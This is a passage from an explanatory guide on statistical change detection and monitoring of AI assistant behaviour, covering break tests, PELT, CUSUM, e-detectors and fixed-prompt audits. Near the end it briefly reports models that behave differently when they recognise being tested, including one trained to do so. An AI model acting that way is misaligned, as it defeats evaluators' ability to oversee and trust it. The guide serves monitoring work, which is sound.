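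Bai's intervals are too narrow when the break is small. Intervals from a method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller contain the true date about as often as they should, but Casini and Perron note that with autocorrelated errors they can cover the whole sample even when the break is very large. Hansen compared the two methods on US growth. There was clear evidence of a break in the variance, and Bai's 90% interval for its date ran from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983, while the Elliott–Müller interval ran from late 1980 to late 1993. The evidence of a break in the growth model itself was much weaker, and Bai's interval covered three years while the Elliott–Müller interval covered thirty years. Hansen suggests calculating both intervals. A team that finds they disagree this much should treat the date as unknown.

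### Penalised segmentation and the PELT algorithm

Another approach estimates the number of breaks and their dates together. It gives each segment a score C for how badly a single average fits it, then chooses the breaks that minimize the sum of these scores plus a fixed penalty β for each break. A break is therefore included only if it lowers the sum of the scores by more than β. For changes in an average, C can be the sum of squared differences from the segment's own average, divided by the daily variance.

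A common penalty is β = p ln n, where p is the number of parameters that each break adds. If the company counts both the new average and the date of the break, p is 2 and the penalty is 2 × ln 90, or 9.0. With one segment for all 90 days, the cost is 106.1. A break after day 60 reduces the cost of the fit to 88.0, and the penalty brings the total to 97.0. This is lower than 106.1, so the method includes the break.

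*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost segmentation without trying them all. Let Q(s) be the lowest possible cost for the first s days.

1. Set Q(0) to −β, which cancels the penalty for the first segment, and start a list of candidate dates that contains only day 0.
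2. Take the next day, s. For each candidate t on the list, suppose the last break came after day t, and calculate Q(t) + C(t+1 to s) + β.
3. Store the smallest of these totals as Q(s), along with the t that produced it.
4. Remove every candidate t for which Q(t) + C(t+1 to s) is at least Q(s), then add s to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last day. The t stored for that day is the final break, the t stored for that break is the one before it, and so on back to day 0.

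The pruning in step 4 never discards a date that the best segmentation will need. Suppose the total for reaching day s with the last break at t, without the penalty for a new break, is at least Q(s). Then on any later day, a last break at s will give a total no higher than a last break at t, because splitting a segment never makes its fit worse.

PELT's pruning keeps the list short when breaks are frequent, so its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the data. With too few breaks, it can grow with the square of the length. Speed hardly matters for 90 days of data, but it does for a team with thousands of hourly series. Binary segmentation, an older method, is usually faster. It finds the best single break, splits the data there and repeats the search in each part, but it never reconsiders an earlier split. Killick and colleagues used both methods to look for changes in the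 variability of hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found 6 and missed every transition between winter storms and summer calm from 2008 to 2012.

PELT finds the best segmentation for a given penalty, but the company must still choose the penalty. To allow for an autocorrelation of 0.5, it can triple the penalty to 27. PELT then no longer reports the break, because the break improves the fit by only 18.1. If the company counts only the new average as a parameter, the tripled penalty is 13.5 and PELT reports the break again. Both ways of counting are defensible, which suggests that the evidence for a break is borderline.

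### Autocorrelation, drift and long memory

Autocorrelated noise produces runs of high and low days that look like short regimes. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) shows this with about 4,000 measurements from a probe travelling down a borehole, where a real break marks a boundary between rock layers. A standard method that assumes independent noise reported far too many breaks. Raising the penalty for each added break reduced the number but still left too many.

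Slow drift can also look like a break. Suppose the flag rate climbs steadily from 2.0% to 2.9% over the 90 days. The average for the second half is 0.45 percentage points above the average for the first, and if the days are independent, F is 11 at the midpoint. The test would report a break around day 45, although nothing happened then. Rejecting a constant average does not prove that the change was sudden, so the company should also check whether a straight line fits the data better than a step.

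Long memory is a more persistent form of autocorrelation. In the model used so far, the correlation between values k days apart soon becomes negligible as k grows. With long memory it falls in proportion to k^(2d − 1), with d between 0 and ½, so slowly that the sum of the correlations is infinite. The series can then stay above or below its long-run average for long stretches with no change in the process. According to *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, many tests for breaks wrongly report one in such data, and most tests for long memory wrongly report it in data with breaks. The paper's remedy is to split the series at the estimated break and test each part for long memory. If the break explained the persistence, little should remain within the parts, but ninety days of data are too few to show this reliably.

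Correcting for autocorrelation is therefore necessary, but a poor correction can hide a real break. A level shift makes neighbouring days resemble one another, because days on the same side of it have similar values. If the company estimates the noise around a single average for all 90 days, it counts the shift itself as noise and autocorrelation. The table shows the corrected F when the true autocorrelation is 0.5.

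| Rate after day 60 | F, noise estimated around two averages | F, noise estimated around one average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 3.2% | 24 | 6.9 |
| 4.4% | 97 | 5.4 |
| 6.8% | 387 | 3.1 |

In the last column, a bigger shift eventually gives a smaller F, and no shift reaches the unknown-date threshold. Casini and Perron describe simulations of one version of the test where the chance of detecting a break fell to zero as the break grew. Estimating the noise around two averages solves the problem for one break. If there are two breaks and the test allows for only one, the unmodelled break inflates the noise estimate in the same way, which is another reason to use the double-maximum test.

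Analysts can also estimate the noise from day-to-day differences. A level shift after day 60 affects only one of the 89 differences between neighbouring days, and a robust measure of spread is barely affected by a single unusual value. Romano and colleagues estimate autocorrelation and drift from differences like these, over gaps of one day, two days and so on. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for autocorrelation that remains reliable when the average shifts often.

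With a good estimate of the autocorrelation, the company can either remove it before looking for breaks or include it in the model of the breaks. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes both options. To remove it, the company subtracts half of each day's rate from the next day's. That halves the shift from 0.6 to 0.3 points and reduces the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.55. F for the new series is again about 6, so both corrections give the same answer when the date of the possible break is known.

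A joint model can gain some power by using the day-to-day change at the break. If the autocorrelation were 0.9, the flag rate would vary widely over several weeks, but the typical difference between neighbouring days would be only 0.28 points. A sudden rise of 0.6 points would stand out in the daily differences even if it were hard to see in the long averages. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) derives the most powerful linear test for a known autocorrelation, and Romano and colleagues show that such a test gives more weight to the days on either side of the break as autocorrelation rises.

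Romano and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called DeCAFS. It treats each observation as the sum of a level and autocorrelated noise. The level can drift a little every day and occasionally jump. In simulations without drift, increasing the penalty worked surprisingly well up to an autocorrelation of about 0.5. Above that, DeCAFS was the most accurate method in series that contained breaks. The company's autocorrelation is at the edge of that range, so tripling the penalty is reasonable. Drift remains hard to separate from noise, because a level that drifts a lot produces data much like a constant level with highly autocorrelated noise.

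In *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*, Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020) rank possible breaks by the contrast between the averages on either side. They then look for large drops in contrast down the ranking, since real breaks should have much higher contrast than random fluctuations. Finally, they estimate the autocorrelation with the candidate breaks already in the model, and discard groups of candidates that don't improve the fit enough.

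Their simulations show that detecting breaks remains hard when autocorrelation is high. In one setting, autocorrelation was 0.9 and each series had 2,000 observations. In 1,000 series without breaks, the new method raised no false alarms, while DeCAFS reported breaks in more than half, even though the data followed its model. When the series contained 15 breaks, each two to four standard deviations in size, the new method found the right number only 32% of the time. In a setting with more moderate dependence and five breaks, it found the right number 87% of the time and DeCAFS 77%. The company's shift is slightly less than one standard deviation, in a series of only 90 days, so the company is unlikely to get a confident answer from the flag rate alone, whichever method it uses.

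### A break near the end of the data

These tests are worst at detecting recent changes, which monitoring teams care about most. The table shows roughly how many days at 2.6% must follow a 60-day baseline at 2.0% before each method reports a break, if the observed averages match those rates exactly. Noise moves the observed averages, so the chance of detection at these lengths is only about one half.

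| Method | Independent days | Autocorrelation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chow test, known date | 5 | 17 |
| Quandt–Andrews test, 15% trimming | 12 | 58 |
| PELT, penalty of 2 ln n, tripled for autocorrelation | 12 | 70 |

Chow's test can check any date for a break, including a recent one. But with only five days of data after the release, it relies on the noise being close to normal, because an average over so few days still reflects the shape of the daily distribution. An outage on one of those days could produce a significant result by itself.

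The Quandt–Andrews test can't place a break in the last 13 of 90 days. Suppose the rate rose to 2.6% a week before the end. If days are independent, F would be 5.9 at the true date, but the latest date tested is day 76. The second average at that date mixes seven days from before the rise with seven from after it, so F is only 2.6. Bai–Perron tests have the same limitation, because their last segment must also reach the minimum length. Less trimming would allow later dates but raise the threshold for every date.

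PELT can in principle place a break just before the last day, so it is vulnerable to additive outliers. A single day more than about three standard deviations from the average can improve the fit by more than the penalty of 9 and become its own segment. A minimum segment length of a week prevents this but delays detection by a week.

Hansen describes a separate test, which Andrews proposed in 2003, for breaks at the end of a sample. For an average, it measures how far the last few days lie from the overall level, then does the same for every earlier run of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier runs that deviate at least as much. A 60-day baseline contains 54 overlapping runs of seven days, so the latest week is significant at the 5% level if no more than two of them were as extreme. The test doesn't require normally distributed noise, and the earlier runs have the same autocorrelation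 as the latest one. But the p-value is rough, because the 54 runs overlap heavily and contain only about eight separate weeks of information. The 5% threshold, like the others here, is valid only for a single test, so a company that repeats the test every morning needs a method designed for data that keep arriving.

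## Watching a live stream for a change

Suppose the company repeats its comparison every morning. It averages all the daily rates since the baseline ended, tests that average against 2.0% at the 5% level, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant. If nothing has changed, the first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further test increases the chance of at least one. If the days are independent and the baseline average is known exactly, that chance reaches about 19% after 10 days, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

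The chance of a false alarm keeps growing toward certainty. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average's largest excursions after n days are about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors. That figure grows very slowly, from 1.97 at 1,000 days to 2.29 at a million, but it has no upper limit, so the average eventually crosses 1.96 or any other fixed threshold. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an analyst who takes a test designed for a fixed set of past data and reruns it each time new data arrive will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability one.

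### A boundary that widens with time

Chu and colleagues use a historical period, which they assume was stable, to establish what is normal. The analyst then compares new data with a boundary that widens over time, so that the chance of ever crossing it without a real change stays near a chosen level, such as 5%. This control is approximate and improves as the historical period gets longer.

To monitor an average, the company can add up the differences between each new daily rate and the baseline average. With m baseline days and n new days, a boundary of this kind raises an alarm when the sum, in either direction, exceeds

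s × √(n(1 + n/m)) × √(7.78 + ln(1 + m/n)),

where s is the daily standard deviation. The first two factors give the standard deviation of the sum, including the error in the baseline average. The last factor replaces the usual 1.96. It is 3.4 on the first day and falls towards 2.8, but the boundary as a whole widens from 3.5 daily standard deviations on day 1 to 20 on day 30.

If the flag rate rises to 2.6% as soon as monitoring starts, and the observed rates match that level exactly, the sum crosses the boundary on day 13 if days are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, it crosses on day 54. If the rise comes after 100 quiet days, the alarm comes 81 days after the rise, even with independent days, because the boundary has widened by then. Chu and colleagues also found in simulations that detection time depends on when the break occurs, as well as on its size and the noise.

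The method depends on the historical period being stable. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020), which extends the method to other economic models, describes this period as known, "or at least assumed", to be free of structural change. If the period does contain a change, the monitor compares new data with a mixture of two regimes. Suppose the rise to 2.6% began 15 days before the company's baseline ended. The baseline average would be 2.15% and its standard deviation 0.68 points, so the alarm would come on day 31 instead of day 13.

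An unstable baseline can also cause a misleading alarm. If the rate fell from 2.6% to 2.0% halfway through the baseline period and stayed there, the baseline average is 2.3%. After about five months, the monitor would report a drop that happened before monitoring began. The company can first test the baseline for a break, though the test may miss a recent one.

### Average run length and the chance of any false alarm

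Most control charts meet a less strict standard. They control only the average time to a false alarm (the average run length), so one will eventually occur. If a chart has an average run length of 370 days and the same chance of a false alarm every day, it has a 63% chance of raising one within a year. Half of such charts will have raised one by day 256.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes how, in a newer family of monitors, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm slows detection. The delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit. A monitor that controls only the average run length can detect a change in its third year as quickly as one in its first month.

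The better choice depends on how the company will respond to an alarm. Xie lists possible responses, from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. A company that plans to monitor for years and responds with a short investigation can tolerate a false alarm every year or so. If the response is hard to reverse, such as ending a contract with a provider, the stricter standard makes more sense.

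### Shewhart and CUSUM charts

A Shewhart chart checks each day's rate separately and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the baseline average, which for the company means below 0.11% or above 3.89%. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the chance of an alarm on a day without a change is 0.27%, so the average run length is 370 days. After a shift of one standard deviation, the daily chance rises to 2.28%, so the chart takes 44 days on average to detect the shift.

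A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which goes back to Page's 1954 paper, combines evidence from successive days. The company first converts each rate to y, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations. It then updates two sums that start at zero:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − k).

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. Teams usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. While nothing has changed, subtracting k pulls both sums back towards zero. After a rise of one standard deviation, C⁺ grows by 0.5 a day on average.

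The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm. In the last column, both sums start at h/2 instead of zero.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 430.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
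| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution. For the CUSUM, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives 469 and 10.3, close to the table's 465.4 and 10.4. The company's rise of 0.6 points is slightly less than one standard deviation, so its delays would be about 49 days for the Shewhart chart and 11 days for the CUSUM.

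The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts faster than a plain CUSUM, and according to the chapter, factories often run both. A head start is useful just after a repair, when the team wants to know quickly if the repair failed.

The chapter also works through an example with 15 simulated observations. Their standard deviation is 5, and their mean rises from 50 to between 56 and 57 after the seventh observation. No point crosses the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the 12th observation, the fifth after the change. The CUSUM is worse at dating the change than at detecting it. A common estimate of when the change began is the first observation after the sum was last at zero. Here that is the second observation, which is six too early.

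Subtracting half the shift makes each day's term, y − 0.5, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio when the data are normally distributed. The ratio is the probability of the day's value after a rise of one standard deviation, divided by its probability under the baseline. A CUSUM of 5 therefore means the recent data are e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the rise as under the baseline. Shin and colleagues note that no other monitor with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided the distributions before and after the change are both known.

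### What autocorrelation does to the charts

These run lengths assume that days are independent, but the company's days have an autocorrelation of 0.5. The chapter calculates its CUSUM figures with a software package whose manual, Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, specifies "normally distributed independent data".

Autocorrelation is a bigger problem for charts that combine days, because a run of high days raises the sum just as a real shift would. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on monitoring the air around museum objects, warns that CUSUM charts are particularly sensitive to it. In an approximate calculation for the company, an autocorrelation of 0.5 cuts the CUSUM's average run length from 465 days to about 45. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) also found that false alarms come sooner in a variant of the CUSUM as positive correlation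 rises.

A Shewhart chart is less affected if its limits use the true spread, because autocorrelation doesn't change the chance that any one day crosses them. But engineers often estimate the spread from differences between neighbouring days, which autocorrelation makes smaller. Thaga and Yadavalli (2007), in *Max-EWMA Chart for Autocorrelated Processes*, warn that the usual estimates can be far too low. Using neighbouring days, the company would estimate a spread of about 0.45 points instead of 0.63, and about one day in 30 would then cross the limits even though nothing had changed. Charts that track several quantities have a similar problem. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) studied a two-variable chart designed for an average run length of 370 and found that false alarms became much more frequent as the dependence grew.

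*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes two usual remedies, one of which is to keep the original data and adjust the chart for the autocorrelation. For the company's CUSUM, this means raising h from 5 to between 11 and 12, which restores the average run length to about 465 days but increases the detection delay from 11 days to nearly four weeks.

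The other remedy is to remove the autocorrelation, as in the tests on past data, by predicting each day from the day before and charting the prediction errors, or residuals. On the first day of a rise to 2.6%, the residual is 0.6 points higher on average, but from the second day it is only 0.3 points higher, because the prediction already includes half the rise. A chart of residuals is therefore most likely to detect a shift on its first day. A CUSUM tuned to the smaller, lasting shift in the residuals takes about 26 days to detect the rise, so the two remedies perform about equally well here.

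Larsen and colleagues search a moving window of recent residuals for this pattern of a full shift followed by a partial one. In their simulations, the method was about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM of residuals and identified the right date more often.

A team without a good model of the autocorrelation can set its threshold by resampling. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this with a block bootstrap, which builds artificial series from blocks of consecutive stable data and so keeps most of the short-range autocorrelation. The analyst adjusts the CUSUM's threshold until the artificial series have the desired average run length. The company's 60 days contain only six separate ten-day blocks, so its threshold would be rough.

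### Bayesian online change-point detection

The charts described so far give only an alarm or no alarm. Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, gives a probability for every possible date of the latest change. It tracks how many days the current regime has lasted, which Adams and MacKay call the "run length". This is different from the average run length of a control chart.

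The company must first choose H, the chance of a change on any given day, and a prior distribution for the level after a change. Each day, the method updates the probability P(a) of every possible age a:

1. For each age a, calculate π(x | a), the probability of today's rate x given the last a days of data.
2. If the regime continues, its age becomes a + 1, with weight P(a) × π(x | a) × (1 − H).
3. If the regime ends, the age returns to 0, with weight equal to the sum over all ages of P(a) × π(x | a) × H.
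4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The answer can depend heavily on the priors. Suppose the company treats its baseline average as exact and its days as independent, then observes 14 days at 2.6%. The table shows the resulting probability that a change has occurred since monitoring began, using a normal prior centred on 2.0% for new levels.

| Standard deviation of new levels | One change expected per 100 days | One change expected per 1,000 days |
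|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 75% | 23% |
| 3 points | 49% | 9% |

The same two weeks of data give a probability anywhere from 9% to 75%, depending on the priors. The wider prior lowers the probability because it puts most of its weight on large changes, and a rise of 0.6 points would be unusually small. More data would eventually outweigh the priors, but a monitoring team wants to decide before then. A log of past provider updates could help the company choose H, although it would not include unannounced updates.

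Raising an alarm at, say, 90% probability doesn't guarantee any particular average run length. The company would have to simulate unchanged data to find out how often such alarms occur. It would also have to include autocorrelation in π(x | a).

### E-detectors as bets against no change

An e-detector measures the evidence for a change as the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the company stakes a new imaginary dollar every day on the flag rate being above 2.0%, and also stakes everything it has won so far. Its total M changes according to

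M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ r_t), with M₀ = 0,

where r_t is the day's rate minus 2.0, in percentage points, and λ is the size of the bet. A flag rate can't fall below zero, so r_t is never below −2.0, and any λ under 0.5 keeps the total positive. The table uses λ = 0.4 and five days that average 2.6%.

| Day | Flag rate | 1 + λr | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.96 | 2.15 |
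| 3 | 3.2% | 1.48 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.20 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.32 | 10.29 |

If the rate had been exactly 2.0% every day, M would have risen by 1 each day and reached 5. Turning a five-dollar stake into ten dollars is weak evidence that the rate rose.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from this accounting. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the expected total never exceeds the amount staked, one dollar a day. If the company raises an alarm when M reaches 465, it has at least 465 dollars then, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 465 days. Shin and colleagues prove this without assuming a normal distribution, a known spread, or even the same distribution every day.

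This generality makes detection slower. With the rate at a constant 2.6%, M reaches 465 on day 21, while the CUSUM with h = 5 raises an alarm on day 12. The CUSUM can use a lower threshold because its designer knows the distribution of unchanged data and can calculate how often the CUSUM would cross the threshold without a change. The best size for the bet depends on the shift, which is unknown, so Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors with different bets. The average keeps the guarantee.

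An e-detector was applied to the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. It was set to detect a rise in the average difference from −1 or below to above 1, with an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The only assumption was that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. The e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

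The guarantee doesn't require independent observations, but each bet must be fair given everything observed so far. The company's simple bet isn't, because with an autocorrelation of 0.5, a day at 2.8% makes the expected rate for the next day 2.4%, so betting that it will exceed 2.0% wins on average even if nothing has changed. The bet becomes fair if the company instead bets that the rate will exceed the predicted rate, but then only half of a lasting rise counts from the second day onwards, as in a chart of residuals. Xie makes the related point that because language models' interactions depend on earlier ones, the relevant change may be in how the scores behave given the past.

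### Learning what to monitor

All these methods monitor a number chosen in advance, such as the flag rate, and can miss changes that don't affect it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to measure while it runs.

Their method looks for the most likely date of a change in the past data and trains a classifier to tell the texts or images before that date from those after it. The classifier then scores how closely the next observation resembles the later group. The bet's return is this score minus the average score of a calibration set, a sample from before monitoring began. The total follows the same update formula, with λ = 0.5. The guarantee still holds if the classifier is updated after every observation, as long as the updates never use the calibration set or the observation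 about to be scored.

The method estimates the true average under no change from the calibration set, so it controls the average run length exactly only in the limit of a very large set. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 observations were enough for the actual average run length to match or exceed the target. With 10, it fell short only at the longest target, 10,000.

They then compared these adaptive monitors with monitors that used a fixed measure, on three sources of real data. They introduced changes into two of these. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in another.

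The third source contained a real change, a February 2026 model update to an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for doctors in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor disclosed little beyond the date of the update. The monitors read the doctors' edits to 300 drafts from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after.

Zhou and colleagues measured delay as the average number of observations between the change and the alarm, at a range of target run lengths. On the restaurant reviews, the fastest adaptive monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. This monitor was only slightly slower than one given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the same topic was surprisingly slow. On the bird photographs, the fastest monitor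 combined such questions with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text or image.

On the scribe data, all the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings, alone or in the combination, worked best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The question-based monitor was slower but more informative. It showed that doctors were removing unnecessary content less often after the update, which agreed with what the rheumatologists reported. If a stream ended without an alarm, the delay was counted only up to the end of the stream, so the averages understate the delay of monitors that missed the change.

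The method assumes independent observations, and the experiments could not test what happens when that assumption fails. Even for the scribe, Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random from the periods before and after the update. This removed any trend within each period and any clustering of similar notes from the same day. In live use, a busy week or a temporary change of staff could look like a lasting shift.

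The figure of 30 also doesn't apply at the company's flag rate. At a rate of 2.0%, 30 conversations have a 55% chance of containing no flags, so they are a poor guide to the normal level. The company's volume is a problem too, because the longest run length in the simulations, 10,000 observations, is only five days of its traffic. To get one false alarm every 465 days, the company would need a target of 930,000 conversations, and a small error in the calibration average would have far longer to accumulate.

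### What each method must know about the baseline

The more a method knows about normal behaviour, the faster it can be, and the more it depends on that knowledge being right.

| Method | What it must know | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Widening boundary | A stable historical period and its long-run noise, including autocorrelation | Chance of ever raising one, approximately |
| Shewhart chart | Average, spread and shape of the distribution's tails | Average run length |
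| CUSUM chart | Average, spread, distribution, autocorrelation and the shift to look for | Average run length |
| Bayesian detection | Distribution within a regime, frequency of changes and likely new levels | None without further calibration |
| E-detector | Expected value given the past, and bounds on the data | Average run length, as a guaranteed minimum |
| Adaptive betting | A sample of independent observations from before any change | Average run length, approximately |

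An error in the baseline average does more harm when a method adds up data from many days. If the company's estimate is one standard error too low, the Shewhart chart's average run length falls by about a fifth and the CUSUM's by almost two thirds, even when the days are independent.

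## Checking a model with fixed test prompts

The monitors described so far watch live conversations, so a change in what users ask can trigger an alarm even if the assistant hasn't changed. Fixed test prompts prevent these false alarms. The company writes a set of prompts, sends them to the assistant at regular intervals, and compares the answers with those from the baseline period. If medical questions become more common in live conversations, the flag rate rises, but the answers to the fixed prompts stay the same apart from noise. The company can also compare each new answer with the baseline answer to the same prompt.

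Ordinary conversations make poor test prompts because the assistant rarely breaks a rule in them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flagged answers from 2.0% to 2.6%, the company might need as many as 9,800 answers before the change and 9,800 after. Suppose it instead picks prompts near the limits of its rules, where the judge flags 30% of answers. If the change raises the odds of a flag by the same factor for all prompts, that rate becomes 36%, and about 1,000 answers before and 1,000 after are enough. However, the change may affect answers to borderline prompts differently from answers to ordinary ones.

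Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used this design in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* to compare the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. OpenAI had labelled the versions as different, so users could at least tell that the models had changed.

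### One model name, two months apart

Some model names give no such warning. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares tests run under this name in mid-August and early October 2025. Each test used the same 14 opening messages, many of them about conspiracy theories or signs of mania. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the answers for negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

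In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain. There were only 14 conversations, and only the opening messages were fixed, because Kimi K2 wrote the later ones in response to the answers. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative, a smaller gap than in GPT-5's scores. As with Facchini's audit, two tests can't show when the change happened.

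### What fixed prompts miss

Most automated tests use a provider's API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model, but users often see different behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues ran their conversations both through the API and in the ChatGPT interface, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the interface, and it referred users to sources of help about 40 times as often in the interface.

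The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, that led to six weeks of complaints about quality. One was a system prompt instruction to write less, which Anthropic added on April 16 and removed four days later because it had hurt coding quality. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. As InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, the changes did not affect the API or the model's weights, so fixed prompts sent to the API would have missed all three.

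A team can avoid this blind spot by sending its prompts through the finished product. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations this way for 30 days from September 13, 2026. Twice a day, each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, and of 15 imagined reforms from 1 to 5. The second run immediately followed the first and used an identical prompt, so comparing the two measured how much scores varied without a change in the prompt. For the presidential actions, the two runs differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day. A team that wants the lowest noise should therefore fix the order of its prompts as well as their wording.

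Three changes stood out from this noise:

- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on September 27. Its comments on the presidential actions became about three times as long, its stated confidence fell by about one point out of five, and both stayed at their new levels.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16% longer on six days. On the same days, it gave a different date for the end of its training data.
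- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. It gave a score of zero to 8% of actions at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days.

Mistral's change was a level shift within the 30 days. Both Claude models returned to their usual behaviour within days, so a team that had replaced its baseline at the first sign of change would have had to restore the old one. The interface gave users no sign of either Claude change, and the cause of the Opus episode is unknown. Vasilyev found all three changes by examining the data afterwards, and smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

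Even test prompts sent through the product cover only the uses the company thought of. If the company wrote its test set before the medical customers arrived, the assistant could handle medical questions badly for months while every test looked normal. The company can add medical prompts later, but those prompts will have no baseline unless the old version of the assistant is still available to answer them.

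A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan describes a study that deliberately trained a model to do this, and cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. But other work Kaplan cites found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. Prompts copied from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but they can't rule the problem out.

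### Log-probability tracking

Running hundreds of prompts every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much cheaper test. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. Most changes to a model affect all its weights, so they shift these numbers slightly for any prompt. The test therefore sends only the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply.

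The log-probabilities of an unchanged model also vary a little between identical requests, for the same reason that answers vary at temperature zero. The method allows for this by comparing two samples of N responses each:

1. For every token that appears in any response, calculate its average log-probability in each sample. If a response doesn't list the token, use the lowest log-probability in that response.
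2. Calculate S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two samples.
3. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

For example, suppose two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in the first sample, and −0.56 and −1.10 in the second. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so S is 0.08. If nothing has changed, random splits of the responses will often give values as large as 0.08, because it doesn't matter which sample a response came from. If they almost never do, the two samples probably came from different systems. This procedure is called a permutation test.

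To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning the model on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One measures the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

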